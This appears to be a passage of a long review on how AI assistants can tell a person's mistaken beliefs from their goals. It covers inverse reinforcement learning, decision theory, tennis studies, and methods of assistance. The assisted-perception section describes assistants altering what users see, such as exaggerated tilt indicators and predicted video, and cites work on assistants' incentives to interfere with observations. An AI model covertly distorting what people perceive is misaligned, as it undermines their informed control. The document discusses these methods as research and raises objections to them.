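These arguments make it likely that the reasonable explanation is complex. But step 4 requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. If behaviour comes from goals and beliefs, that program might contain them, and the reasonable explanation would then be almost as short as the absurd ones. Human brains may not be organised so neatly. Even if they are, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one, so simplicity still isn't enough to choose between them.

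### An older problem in philosophy

Frank Ramsey addressed the same difficulty in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. A person's choice between gambles depends on how likely they think the outcomes are and on how much they want them. Ramsey wanted to measure both from choices alone.

He started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads, and called it ethically neutral. Suppose the walker prefers coffee to tea. One gamble gives her coffee for heads and tea for tails, and the other gives her the reverse. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, then

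U(coffee)·P + U(tea)·(1 − P) = U(tea)·P + U(coffee)·(1 − P),

where U is the value of a drink to her and P is her probability of heads. Since the drinks differ in value, P must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* work out.

An observer can then use this even gamble to put her likes and dislikes on one scale, and use that scale to measure her other beliefs. Suppose a safe trip along the cliff is worth −4 to her, a fall is worth −104, and an inland path is worth −14. If she is indifferent between the two paths, she puts the chance of falling at (14 − 4)/(104 − 4), or 0.10.

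The weak point is the −4, because to measure it the observer has to find out how the walker ranks a trip along the edge that is certain to be safe, and she may not believe such a trip exists. Leonard Savage's theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) has a similar difficulty. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities explains them in his framework. His proof relies on constant acts, which have the same outcome whatever the world is like. For the walker, one such act would take her safely along the edge even if the edge is deadly. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) treats constant acts as a problem for the theory and proposes a solution.

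Savage's unique probabilities also depend on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Suppose the walker is indifferent between winning £10 if the rock is wet and winning £10 if it is dry. Savage's theory gives wet and dry rock a probability of one half each. But she might enjoy the money twice as much on dry days, when the village café puts its tables outside. Then her indifference means that she gives wet rock a probability of two thirds and dry rock one third.

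An observer can always make this kind of trade by multiplying the value of everything that happens in one state by a positive number, dividing the probability of that state by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The person's preferences stay the same. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences. Even if a person has numerical beliefs and obeys all the axioms, nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are those beliefs. An assistant that offered the walker bets, instead of watching her walk, would therefore still have to assume something about how much she values winning in each state.

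### What people assume about each other

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked what could justify preferring one account of a stranger's mind to another. Davidson's principle of charity is that an interpreter should assume most of the stranger's beliefs are true, as far as the interpreter can tell. Lewis suggested in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) that we should credit a person with the beliefs and desires we would have had in their place.

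The assistant knows the rock is dry. If it applies Davidson's principle crudely and assumes that the walker knows this too, it will infer that she dislikes edges. Standard inverse reinforcement learning similarly assumes that the person knows the true dynamics. Davidson himself allowed for errors that an interpreter could explain. Under Lewis's version, the assistant considers what it would have believed if it had seen only what she has seen. If she has only looked at the dark rock from a distance, the assistant would probably have thought the rock was wet.

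Lewis doubted that two very different accounts of a person could both satisfy every proper constraint on interpretation. He thought that finding such a pair would show that we hadn't yet discovered all the constraints.

Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar position. They note that people constantly judge what others want and how rationally others are acting, and that these judgements often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. These "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish them.

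In one example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens. He is playing very confidently, but she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations because the goals are opposite and so are the beliefs.

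In real life we could learn more by watching Alice play another hand in which she knew what Bob was holding. But we would still be assuming that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts sensibly on what she knows. If her goal could differ between hands, or she could plan perversely, we could learn nothing about the first hand from the second.

An assistant can borrow assumptions about people's beliefs and goals from human psychology. Suppose its designers judge that nine out of ten people who avoid a cliff are afraid of falling, and that the tenth dislikes the edge itself. The assistant would then start with odds of nine to one that a walker who avoids the cliff has a belief worth checking. This seems a sensible starting point, but the odds come entirely from the designers' judgment. Observing her walks would not change them, even if she disliked the edge itself, because she would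 avoid the cliff in either case.

Researchers can also build in assumptions about planning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This helps when the person has one of the biases in the model. If they have a different one, the algorithm may attribute the resulting behaviour to a preference.

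The shared assumptions may also be less universal than they seem to any one group. A 1984 study by Miller, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An assistant that learned how one population interprets people might misread someone from another in a consistent way.

### Predictions that hold under every explanation

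An assistant doesn't always need to choose between the two explanations. Both predict that the walker will go inland again tomorrow. If a landslide raised the penalty of the inland path to 24, both would predict that she would switch to the cliff, where she expects −14. The predictions are the same as long as her beliefs and feelings about the cliff don't change, but they would differ if she learned that the rock was dry.

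*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites proofs that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits a person's behaviour. An assistant could therefore check whether the prediction it needs is one of these before trying to find out what the person wants.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* does something similar for beliefs. It considers AI agents whose internal models are unknown but whose rewards an observer can measure. Being able to measure rewards makes the observer's task easier than an assistant's. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Two internal models can give identical predictions for the usual patients but lead the AI to recommend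 opposite treatments for the new ones.

The observer can at least work out a range for the difference between the AI's ratings of the two treatments. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, this difference could be anything from −1 to 1, but the data on the usual patients narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In other cases, the range lies entirely on one side of zero, so the observer knows that the agent will reject a particular action whichever model it has. This is more likely when the new condition was common in the original data. If most of the usual patients had had that blood pressure, the AI's possible models would have differed less.

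## What extra evidence separates beliefs from goals?

An assistant can't learn whether the walker fears a fall or dislikes edges by watching more walks along the same two paths. It needs other evidence, such as how she behaves when it already knows what she wants, how she responds to a change in the paths, or why she says she goes inland. Each kind of evidence depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

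### Players who want to win

In competitive sport, a player's goal is often obvious. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied where professional players aim their serves. They assumed that the server wants to win the service game (the run of points in which he serves), and valued a win at 1 and a loss at 0. Under this assumption, whether he aims at the receiver's left, right or body depends on his beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the point if it does.

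One estimate of these chances used only the results of the serves, so it approximates the true chances. A second estimate also had to make the server's choices of direction close to optimal, so it shows what he would have to believe for his serving to make sense. Each estimate used 32 parameters to cover every score in the game.

The two estimates often disagreed. If Nadal had chosen the best serve directions given the true chances, he would have won about 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Poor planning doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, because a server who knew the true chances but looked only one point ahead would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the lost games to mistaken beliefs.

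Knowing the goal wasn't enough to infer the server's beliefs, because the researchers also had to assume how far ahead the server plans. The table compares the share of service games players won with the share they would win if their inferred beliefs were true.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Beliefs inferred if he plans one point at a time | Beliefs inferred if he plans the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
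| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

Nadal's serves to Federer imply that he is very pessimistic about his chances if he plans the whole game, but about right overall if he plans one point at a time. Shorter planning horizons usually fitted the data better, but no single horizon fitted best for all ten pairs of players. An assistant that knows what someone wants but misjudges how far ahead they plan could similarly misjudge what they believe.

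Researchers also disagree about whether the players are making mistakes. In theory, a server who mixes his directions well should win equally often with each. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's results fit this prediction closely. Anderson and colleagues reached a different conclusion largely because they let the chance of winning depend on where the player had aimed his previous serves. Without this, they could reject equal chances for only two of their ten pairs. They also acknowledge that players know things the data don't show, such as how tired they are. A server with a sore shoulder might look misinformed because the researchers don't know about his shoulder.

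Even the goal is open to question. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same public database to study how much risk players take on their serves. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. Dupuy assumed that players are perfect maximisers and that they value

P(win the point) + δ · P(win the point in a rally),

where δ measures how much they enjoy winning rallies. The estimated δ was positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76 of them. For Federer it was 0.32. Without this taste for rallies, the average player would serve more aggressively and be 2.4 percentage points more likely to win a match, which would be worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the US Open.

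But a player who overestimates his risk of missing would also serve too cautiously. Anderson and colleagues assumed that players want to win and inferred that their beliefs were false, while Dupuy took the players' beliefs as given and inferred an unusual goal. They studied different choices, so they could both be right. Assuming that a professional athlete only wants to win is about as safe as assumptions about goals get, yet Dupuy, an economist using the same records, reasonably doubted it.

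### Watching the person in two environments

An assistant that doesn't know the goal can look at how behaviour changes when the environment does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two environments can be enough to determine a reward. They started from a formula for every reward that fits a softmax policy π:

R(s,a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·V(s′).

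In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the unknown long-run values V are the ten free numbers.

Suppose the observer watches the same person in a second environment with different dynamics. This gives a second version of the formula, with its own T, π and V. Since the person's reward hasn't changed, both versions must give the same R for every action in every state. That makes 40 equations for 20 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which has no effect on choice. Otherwise, many of the equations repeat each other and the ambiguity remains.

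The footbridge from the earlier example works this way. Before it opened, a walker who dislikes both stages of the short path equally looked the same as one who hates the stage to the viewpoint and loves the stage after it. Once the bridge leads from the viewpoint stage straight to the village, the first walker uses it with probability 0.9975 and the second with probability 0.018. A single crossing therefore favours the first walker's ordinary preferences over the second's by about 55 to 1.

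The theorem requires T to be the dynamics the person plans with. Cao and colleagues take these as known because an observer can estimate them by counting how often each state follows each action. This works for a well-informed person, but the estimate can be badly wrong for the frightened walker, who may plan with different dynamics from the ones observed.

Suppose the rock is wet on Monday, when the true chance of falling is 0.10, and dry on Tuesday, when it is 0. She believes the chance is 0.10 on both days and behaves identically. The assistant uses the true chances and knows that the inland path has a penalty of 8. On Tuesday she can't fall, so it infers that a safe trip along the cliff has a penalty of 14. Her identical behavior on Monday implies an expected penalty of 14 then too, which is possible only if a trip that ends in a fall also has a penalty of 14. Adding the second environment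 has made the assistant's error more dangerous, because it now concludes that she doesn't mind falling off a cliff.

### Changing one part of the explanation

Beliefs can be separated from goals even when the beliefs are inaccurate, if something else stays fixed. According to *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026), An, Hu and Xiao showed in 2021 how to recover both the beliefs and the preferences of people who may be wrong about the dynamics. Their method works given enough variation in people's choices and suitable exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some factor affects one part of the explanation but not another.

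A safety net below the cliff could serve this purpose. Suppose it reduces the penalty for a fall from 100 to 50. If p is again her estimated chance of falling and d is her dislike of edges, the short path is now worth −4 − 50p − d to her. Without the net, the assistant could learn only that 100p + d = 10. With the net, different pairs of p and d that satisfy that equation predict different values for the short path, which gives the assistant a second equation.

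| Explanation | Inland trips without the net | Inland trips with the net |
|---|---|---|
| Only fears a fall (p = 0.10, d = 0) | 99.75% | 73% |
| Some of each (p = 0.06, d = 4) | 99.75% | 95% |
| Only dislikes edges (p = 0, d = 10) | 99.75% | 99.75% |

The assistant has to assume that the net leaves her p and d unchanged, but not that her p is correct. However, the net could raise her p from 0.10 to 0.20 if she takes it as a sign that people often fall here. The short path would then still be worth −14 to her, so she would go inland as often as before, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that she dislikes edges.

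Kristensen and Zhu add two warnings from their work on single choices, in which people can spend effort to learn more before deciding. First, someone who starts out pessimistic enough about an option may never choose it, however good it is, and such choices reveal very little about the person's beliefs. Second, if the data come from many people who differ in ways the researcher can't see, the method recovers their starting beliefs only if the researcher assumes that these are fairly close to the truth, which an assistant looking for serious misconceptions can't safely assume.

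### Telling the walker that the ground is dry

An assistant can also try to change the belief directly. Suppose it tells the walker that the rock is dry and she can't slip. If she feared a fall and believes the message, her p drops to 0, the short path is worth −4 to her, and she takes it with probability 0.982. If she dislikes edges, she learns nothing new and takes the short path with probability only 0.0025. Seeing her take the short path once would therefore favour the fear of falling by about 400 to 1. This would raise the earlier odds of three to one, which a thousand ordinary walks left unchanged, to about 1,200 to 1.

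The test is less informative if she might not believe the message. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she ignores it.

| What she does next | Fears a fall and believes the message | Fears a fall and may ignore the message | Dislikes edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short path | 0.982 | 0.492 | 0.0025 |
| Goes inland | 0.018 | 0.508 | 0.9975 |

A short walk is still strong evidence of fear, at about 200 to 1, but an inland walk is now much weaker evidence of a dislike of edges. If she certainly believed the message, going inland would shift the odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of a dislike of edges. If she may have ignored it, the odds still favour fear, at about 3 to 2. If she were sure to ignore it, her walk would not change the odds.

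The wording of the assistant's message also matters. "The rock is dry" corrects a mistaken belief about the rock's state, but it won't help a walker who thinks this kind of rock is slippery even when dry. She will keep going inland, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that she dislikes edges. The message therefore has to address the chance of falling, or the assistant has to correct each possible misconception in turn. The assistant also can't tell from an inland walk whether someone dislikes edges or made an arithmetic mistake in planning her route.

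People may also change what they do without changing what they believe. A walker who dislikes edges might take the short path once out of politeness. If such walkers do this one time in twenty, a short walk favours fear over dislike by only about 20 to 1. Such compliance may also explain part of the Elfie trial's results. A second or third walk, on a day when the assistant says nothing, would be better evidence than the walk right after the message.

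None of the tennis studies included a test like this, though it would help settle their disagreement. If coaches showed cautious servers accurate figures for their own serves, those with false beliefs should start taking more risks, while those who love rallies should serve as before. Anderson and colleagues call for field experiments to check whether their recommended serves would win more games. They also point to the growth of sports analytics as a sign that players have something to learn about their own chances.

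### Asking about beliefs

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming what they are. If the walker says her chance of falling is 10%, the equation 100p + d = 10 implies that she has no dislike of edges (d = 0). But each percentage point of error in her answer moves the estimate of her dislike by one. If she believes 10% but says 5%, the assistant will attribute half of her avoidance to a dislike she doesn't have. She may also mean something unexpected by "10%", as many people do with forecasts of rain.

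Asking the walker for a number is still better than asking her in ordinary words what she believes. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel et al., 2025) uses a formal language in which a person "believes" something if they give it a probability above some threshold. The walker puts the chance of falling at 0.10, which is below any sensible threshold. If the assistant asks whether she believes she will fall, she can honestly say no, even though that 0.10 chance is her only reason for the detour.

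People also choose which beliefs to mention. Ying and colleagues showed 41 participants an animated player looking for keys in boxes, then asked them to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to say each one. The researchers scored the same statements by how probable they were given the player's actions, how informative they would be to a listener, and whether the belief caused the player's latest moves. The causal score predicted the rankings best, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for probability. The researchers had chosen only plausible statements, so probability had less chance to affect the rankings.

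The participants were describing someone else's beliefs, and they knew the player's goal. If people describe their own beliefs in a similar way, the walker will probably mention the danger of slipping, which the assistant needs to know. She is less likely to mention an assumption that seems too obvious to state. Pollack's user, who wanted to keep Tom out of a mail file, had no reason to say that he thought file permissions applied to Tom.

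### Asking about goals

Asking why someone wants something can show whether it is an end or a means. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that workplace assistants keep a lasting record of users' goals as a network. Each goal has a "why" link to the broader goals it serves and a "how" link to the steps towards it. The record also shows which goals the user stated and which the system inferred, and the user can correct both.

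For the walker, the assistant would start with "go inland" and follow the "why" link. If she says she wants to avoid slipping, the assistant has found a belief it can check. If she says she hates edges, there is no further link to follow. The proposal doesn't include an experiment testing how well this works, and it was not designed to detect false beliefs. But it would let an assistant record what a person wants separately from how they currently hope to get it.

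Molinaro and colleagues warn that people's accounts of their own goals are incomplete, citing a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Dupuy quotes Carlos Alcaraz, who said before a match that he wanted to enjoy himself as much as he could, as evidence that tennis players care about more than winning. But Alcaraz's estimated taste for rallies was only 0.05, and statistically it could easily be zero. He may enjoy something other than rallies, the model may be wrong, or his enjoyment may not affect how he serves.

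Stated beliefs have the same weakness. In Rafferty's spaceship experiment, some mismatches between inferred and stated beliefs may have been errors in the statements, but the experiment had no third measure to show which. The walker may have gone inland for so many years that she has forgotten why, and she may give the scenery as her reason because it sounds sensible.

An assistant can check such an answer against her later behavior. If she says she is afraid of slipping, she should switch to the short path once she is convinced that she can't slip. If she says she takes the inland path for the scenery, she should lose interest in it when fog hides the view.

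### Estimating both with a prior

An assistant that can't change anything or ask anyone can still estimate a person's beliefs and goals together if it starts with assumptions about which beliefs and goals are likely. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) does this using people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. The method takes the robot's true dynamics as given and estimates the person's reward and beliefs.

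1. Give the reward a prior. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the robot is wet, and the weights follow a normal distribution.
2. Give the beliefs a prior. For each state and action, the person has some set of probabilities for the next state, and a Dirichlet distribution describes which sets are likely.
3. Draw possible rewards and beliefs from the current estimates, and work out how a person with each combination would expect the robot to behave.
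4. Predict the person's rating of each demonstration. The prediction is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person's expected policy gives to the robot's actions.
5. Adjust the estimates towards combinations that predict the real ratings well and are plausible under the priors. Return to step 3 until the estimates settle.

For example, suppose the robot takes two actions, and the person's expected policy assigns these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the predicted rating is 3 on a scale with a maximum of 5.

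Gong and Zhang first tested the method on simulated users who watched a robot move around a 7-by-7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some users thought the up and down controls were swapped, and others had all four mixed up. The table gives the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Up and down swapped | All four mixed up |
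|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| A version of Herman's joint algorithm adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard maximum-entropy method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With up and down swapped, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite of the true reward. A user who wants the robot to go up, and thinks the "down" control will take it there, gives high ratings when the robot uses "down". An algorithm that assumes the user understands the controls will therefore infer that the user wants the robot at the bottom.

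The researchers then ran a study with people in which a robot fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but doing so risks spilling the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a wheeled one. The researchers set the humanoid to spill less often than the wheeled robot when using the umbrella, but participants expected the reverse. Before seeing any demonstrations, they rated the risk of spilling at 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

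Gong and Zhang's method correctly inferred from ratings of seven demonstrations per robot that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot. This reversal is milder than the one in the simulation because it concerns a difference between two groups, not what any one person wanted. The groups were also small. Each began with 20 people, and 12 remained after the researchers removed those who had answered too quickly or failed an attention check.

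Gong and Zhang point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem applies when the planning process is unknown, whereas their own method assumes a particular one. But they accept that many combinations of reward and belief can still explain the same ratings, and that adding beliefs to the unknowns makes the problem worse. They rely on priors to choose between combinations that the ratings can't separate.

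In the walker example, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The assistant knows only that the walker's expected loss from falling and her dislike of edges add up to 10. Suppose its designers give each quantity a normal prior centred on zero. If the two priors have the same variance, the most probable explanation is an even split, with p at 0.05 and d at 5. If the prior on the expected loss has three times the variance of the other, the most probable p rises to 0.075 and d falls to 2.5. A prior based on measured beliefs, such as the slip ratings in the Elfie trial, would be less arbitrary, as long as the walker resembles the people who gave the ratings.

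## What should an assistant do with its estimate?

Suppose the walker now travels in a powered cart that the assistant can steer, and she tells the assistant to go inland. The assistant estimates a 75% chance that she wrongly fears a fall and a 25% chance that she simply dislikes edges. It could respond in several ways.

| Response | On the cliff path | Who makes the choice | What the assistant has to know |
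|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out what she meant | Steer towards the outcome she expected | The assistant | What she expects each control to do |
| Change what she sees | Brighten her camera picture so that dry rock no longer looks wet | She does, from an altered picture | How she interprets pictures |
| Inform or remind her | Tell her that the rock is dry | She does | Which of her beliefs is wrong |
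| Ask | Find out why she wants to go inland | Either of them | How far it can trust her answer |
| Leave her alone | Drive inland | She does | That the mistake is cheap, or that she has a good reason |

### Doing what the person meant

Someone who presses a key expects it to lead somewhere. Reddy and colleagues used this to correct people's controls. Their assistant works out what outcome the person expected, using its estimate of their beliefs, and then performs the real action whose outcome is most similar:

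a = argmin KL( T(s′|s,a_h) ‖ T_real(s′|s,a) ).

Here a_h is the action the person chose, T is the dynamics they believe in, and T_real is the true dynamics. "Argmin" means the action a that makes the expression smallest. KL, the sum over next states of T · log(T/T_real), measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose a user presses a key that they expect to move a robot left 90% of the time and otherwise leave it in place. One real action moves the robot left 80% of the time and another 50%, and both otherwise leave it in place. The mismatch is 0.04 for the first and 0.37 for the second, so the assistant performs the first action, even if the key normally does something else.

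The assistant needs to know the person's goals while it is learning their beliefs, but to help them it only needs to know which state they expect next. When the assistant translated key presses this way, the simulated user who ignored inertia tended to move straight to the target.

Like the prior on intended actions, the formula fails when a person expects something that no real action can cause. If the walker steers onto the dry cliff path thinking a fall is possible, the mismatch is infinite for every action, so the formula can't rank the actions.

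Translation doesn't help much when she goes inland either. She expects to arrive in the village unhurt, and both paths would get her there. The two paths score equally unless the state also records her route, in which case the formula picks the inland path she asked for. Translation is most useful for people who are wrong about what a control does.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested translation with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Players fire a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The researchers varied which came first so practice wouldn't favour either condition.

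Some players therefore had assistance before playing any unassisted rounds that the algorithm could learn from, so the researchers gave each player an assistant trained on earlier participants' unassisted play. They later fitted a model to each player's own unassisted rounds and checked that it matched the one the assistant used. In effect, the study tested one shared estimate of how people think the game works.

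With assistance, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. F compares the variation that assistance explains with the variation left over, so these are very large effects for 12 people. Players also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about the game.

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
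|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". The assistant could replace any action a player chose, yet players felt the game followed their intentions more closely. The last two rows suggest that landing was still difficult for them.

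### Was the slower game a belief?

The algorithm inferred that players expected the game to be slower than it was, with weaker forces. Someone who expected this would brake too late and crash, but so would someone who knew exactly how fast the lander was falling and reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention physical reaction time as a reason people find such tasks hard.

The improvement with assistance doesn't show whether players had struggled because of false beliefs or slow reactions. The lander flew about 30% slower on average when the assistant helped, which would help with either problem. Players also went from 18 actions a minute without assistance to 84 with it, so their hands could move faster than they had in the unassisted rounds. That counts against a purely physical limit, but players may have needed the slower flight to decide what to press. The study had no condition that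 slowed the lander without using a model of the players' beliefs.

A simple test would be to freeze the game and ask players where the lander will be one second later. Players with the false belief should guess too high, and players with slow reactions should guess correctly. The assistant would need to know which problem a player has before deciding whether to explain the game's physics, because an explanation would help only the players with the false belief.

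### Changing what the person sees

If a person misreads what they see, an assistant can change the picture to compensate. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, proposed choosing the display õ that brings the person's state belief as close as possible to the assistant's:

õ = argmin KL( b_assistant(s) ‖ b_person(s|õ) ).

To predict what the person will believe after seeing each display, the assistant needs a model of how they interpret observations. It builds this model by asking the person after each task what they were trying to do, then looking for a way of interpreting the observations that would make their actions sensible. Twelve people took part in four tasks.

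| Task | What made it hard | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a handwritten digit | People saw one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, compared with 71.7% for rows in random order |
| Driving a simulated car | The video kept freezing | A prediction of the current view | Better driving, F(1,11) = 41.01 |
| Finding a goal on a grid | The user's map left out some objects | Objects that were on the map and found in only one place | Faster arrival, F(1,11) = 18.02 |
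| Keeping a lunar lander level | Players seemed to underestimate small tilts | A tilt indicator that exaggerated the tilt | Less tilt, F(1,11) = 6.30 |

The researchers created the difficulty in the first three tasks, so they knew what good assistance would look like. The lander task is closer to ordinary life because players brought their own biases to it, and the assistant learned a different amount of exaggeration for each player.

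Reddy and colleagues didn't measure what people believed, so they couldn't tell whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. They could check this with simulated users navigating a house. The share who reached their goal rose from 73% to 100%, and the typical probability they assigned to their true position rose from about 18% to 49%.

An obvious objection is that the assistant sometimes shows people things that aren't true. The driver watched a predicted video instead of a camera feed, and the lander's indicator showed the wrong angle. The researchers themselves describe a "trick" that leads the person to the correct estimate. The digit and grid displays contained nothing false, because the assistant only chose which true information to show first.

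Altering a display can give people accurate beliefs, much as spectacles do by altering what people see, but this depends on the assistant's model of the person staying correct. Suppose a player perceives every tilt as half its real size. When the lander tilts by 10 degrees, the assistant shows 20 so that the player perceives 10. If the player then learns to read the indicator properly, they will perceive 20 degrees and overcorrect. A colleague who already reads it properly would perceive 20 degrees from the start. A predicted video also can't show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the real picture froze.

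An alternative is to leave the image alone and tell the person how to interpret it. Car side mirrors do this with their engraved warning, which Reddy and colleagues mention, that objects may be closer than they appear. An assistant could similarly label the video as a prediction, or show the exaggerated tilt next to the true one.

Even an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly can have reasons to interfere with what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies three. Interference can pass on information that only the assistant has, reveal the person's preferences if the person decides by immediate reward alone, and compensate for irrational decisions. The paper proves that the assistant has no incentive to interfere to learn preferences if the person acts optimally or can communicate their preferences to it. This is a good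 reason to give users a way to say what they want, especially since interference also destroys useful information.

### Reminding and advising

An assistant that talks to people doesn't need to change their controls or displays, but it has to decide when to speak and what to say. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant to do this for their simulated forgetful users, who had to remember an object to choose the correct arm of a maze. At each step, the assistant could stay quiet without penalty, remind the user of something they had seen for a small penalty, or recommend an action for a larger one. Its reward was the user's reward minus any penalties.

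The assistant learned to adapt to its estimate of how fast each user forgot. It rarely interrupted users whose decay rate was 0.3 or below. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and recommendations. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations, because these users would soon forget a reminder. It also learned to wait to interrupt until late in the task, just before the user had to choose an arm.

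For the walker, a reminder might be "You checked the rock this morning and it was dry", and a recommendation might be "Take the cliff path". The reminder lets her work out which path to take herself, and would also help with other decisions that depend on whether the rock is dry.

The learned strategy depends on Zhu and colleagues' assumption that users always believe a reminder but follow a recommendation only when they are uncertain about what to do. The researchers measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the user's policy, −Σ π log π. A user who is equally likely to choose either arm has an entropy of 0.69, and one who is 95% likely to choose the left arm has an entropy of 0.20. If the entropy threshold for following a recommendation were 0.5, only the first user would follow it.

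A user who is confidently wrong would therefore reject every recommendation, and only a reminder could help. Real people plausibly take advice more readily when they are unsure, but they also doubt reminders. The experiment involved no real people, so it can't show how often they would doubt them.

### Waiting until a mistake gets in the way

Zhang and colleagues' MindHelper challenge, from June 2026, tests when a household robot should step in. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot knows this but does nothing while the mistake doesn't affect what he is doing. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

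In its developers' tests, MindClaw intervened at the right moment about 36% of the time when someone needed help, and stayed silent 99.9% of the time when nobody did. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 10.6% and 99.5% on the same measures. MindClaw completed 14.4% of the tasks, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.4.

A model can get a perfect silence score by staying silent throughout. OneThinker, a model for reasoning about video, never intervened, so it scored 100% for silence and 0% for intervention, which gave it 50% on the combined measure.

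MindClaw keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks the objects are. When the researchers removed its record of people's beliefs, it completed none of the tasks. This is good evidence that, at least in this system, the belief estimates contribute to the help it gives. All the people and homes were simulated.

Waiting to help until a mistake blocks someone's task seems sensible for a misplaced apple, but it would never help the walker. Her fear makes her take a longer route every time but doesn't stop her from reaching the village. Waiting could also be dangerous for someone who wrongly thinks an icy path is safe, because nothing blocks their progress until they fall.

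### Explaining the smallest difference

Sometimes the assistant has a good plan that looks wrong to the person. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. The robot looks for the smallest set after which its plan π* would be the best one in the person's eyes:

C(π*, M̂) = min C(π, M̂).

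C is the cost of a plan, M̂ is the person's model after the corrections, and the minimum is over all plans π.

One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. One action, "tuck", does both. A user who doesn't know that the arm must be tucked wonders why the robot tucks it. Telling the user about this requirement is enough to make the plan look sensible.

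That explanation can fail if the user later finds out that the torso must also be low but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. They will then expect the robot to perform a separate "crouch" action. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation that must remain valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, that means telling the user that tucking the arm also lowers the torso and that the robot can't move until its torso is low.

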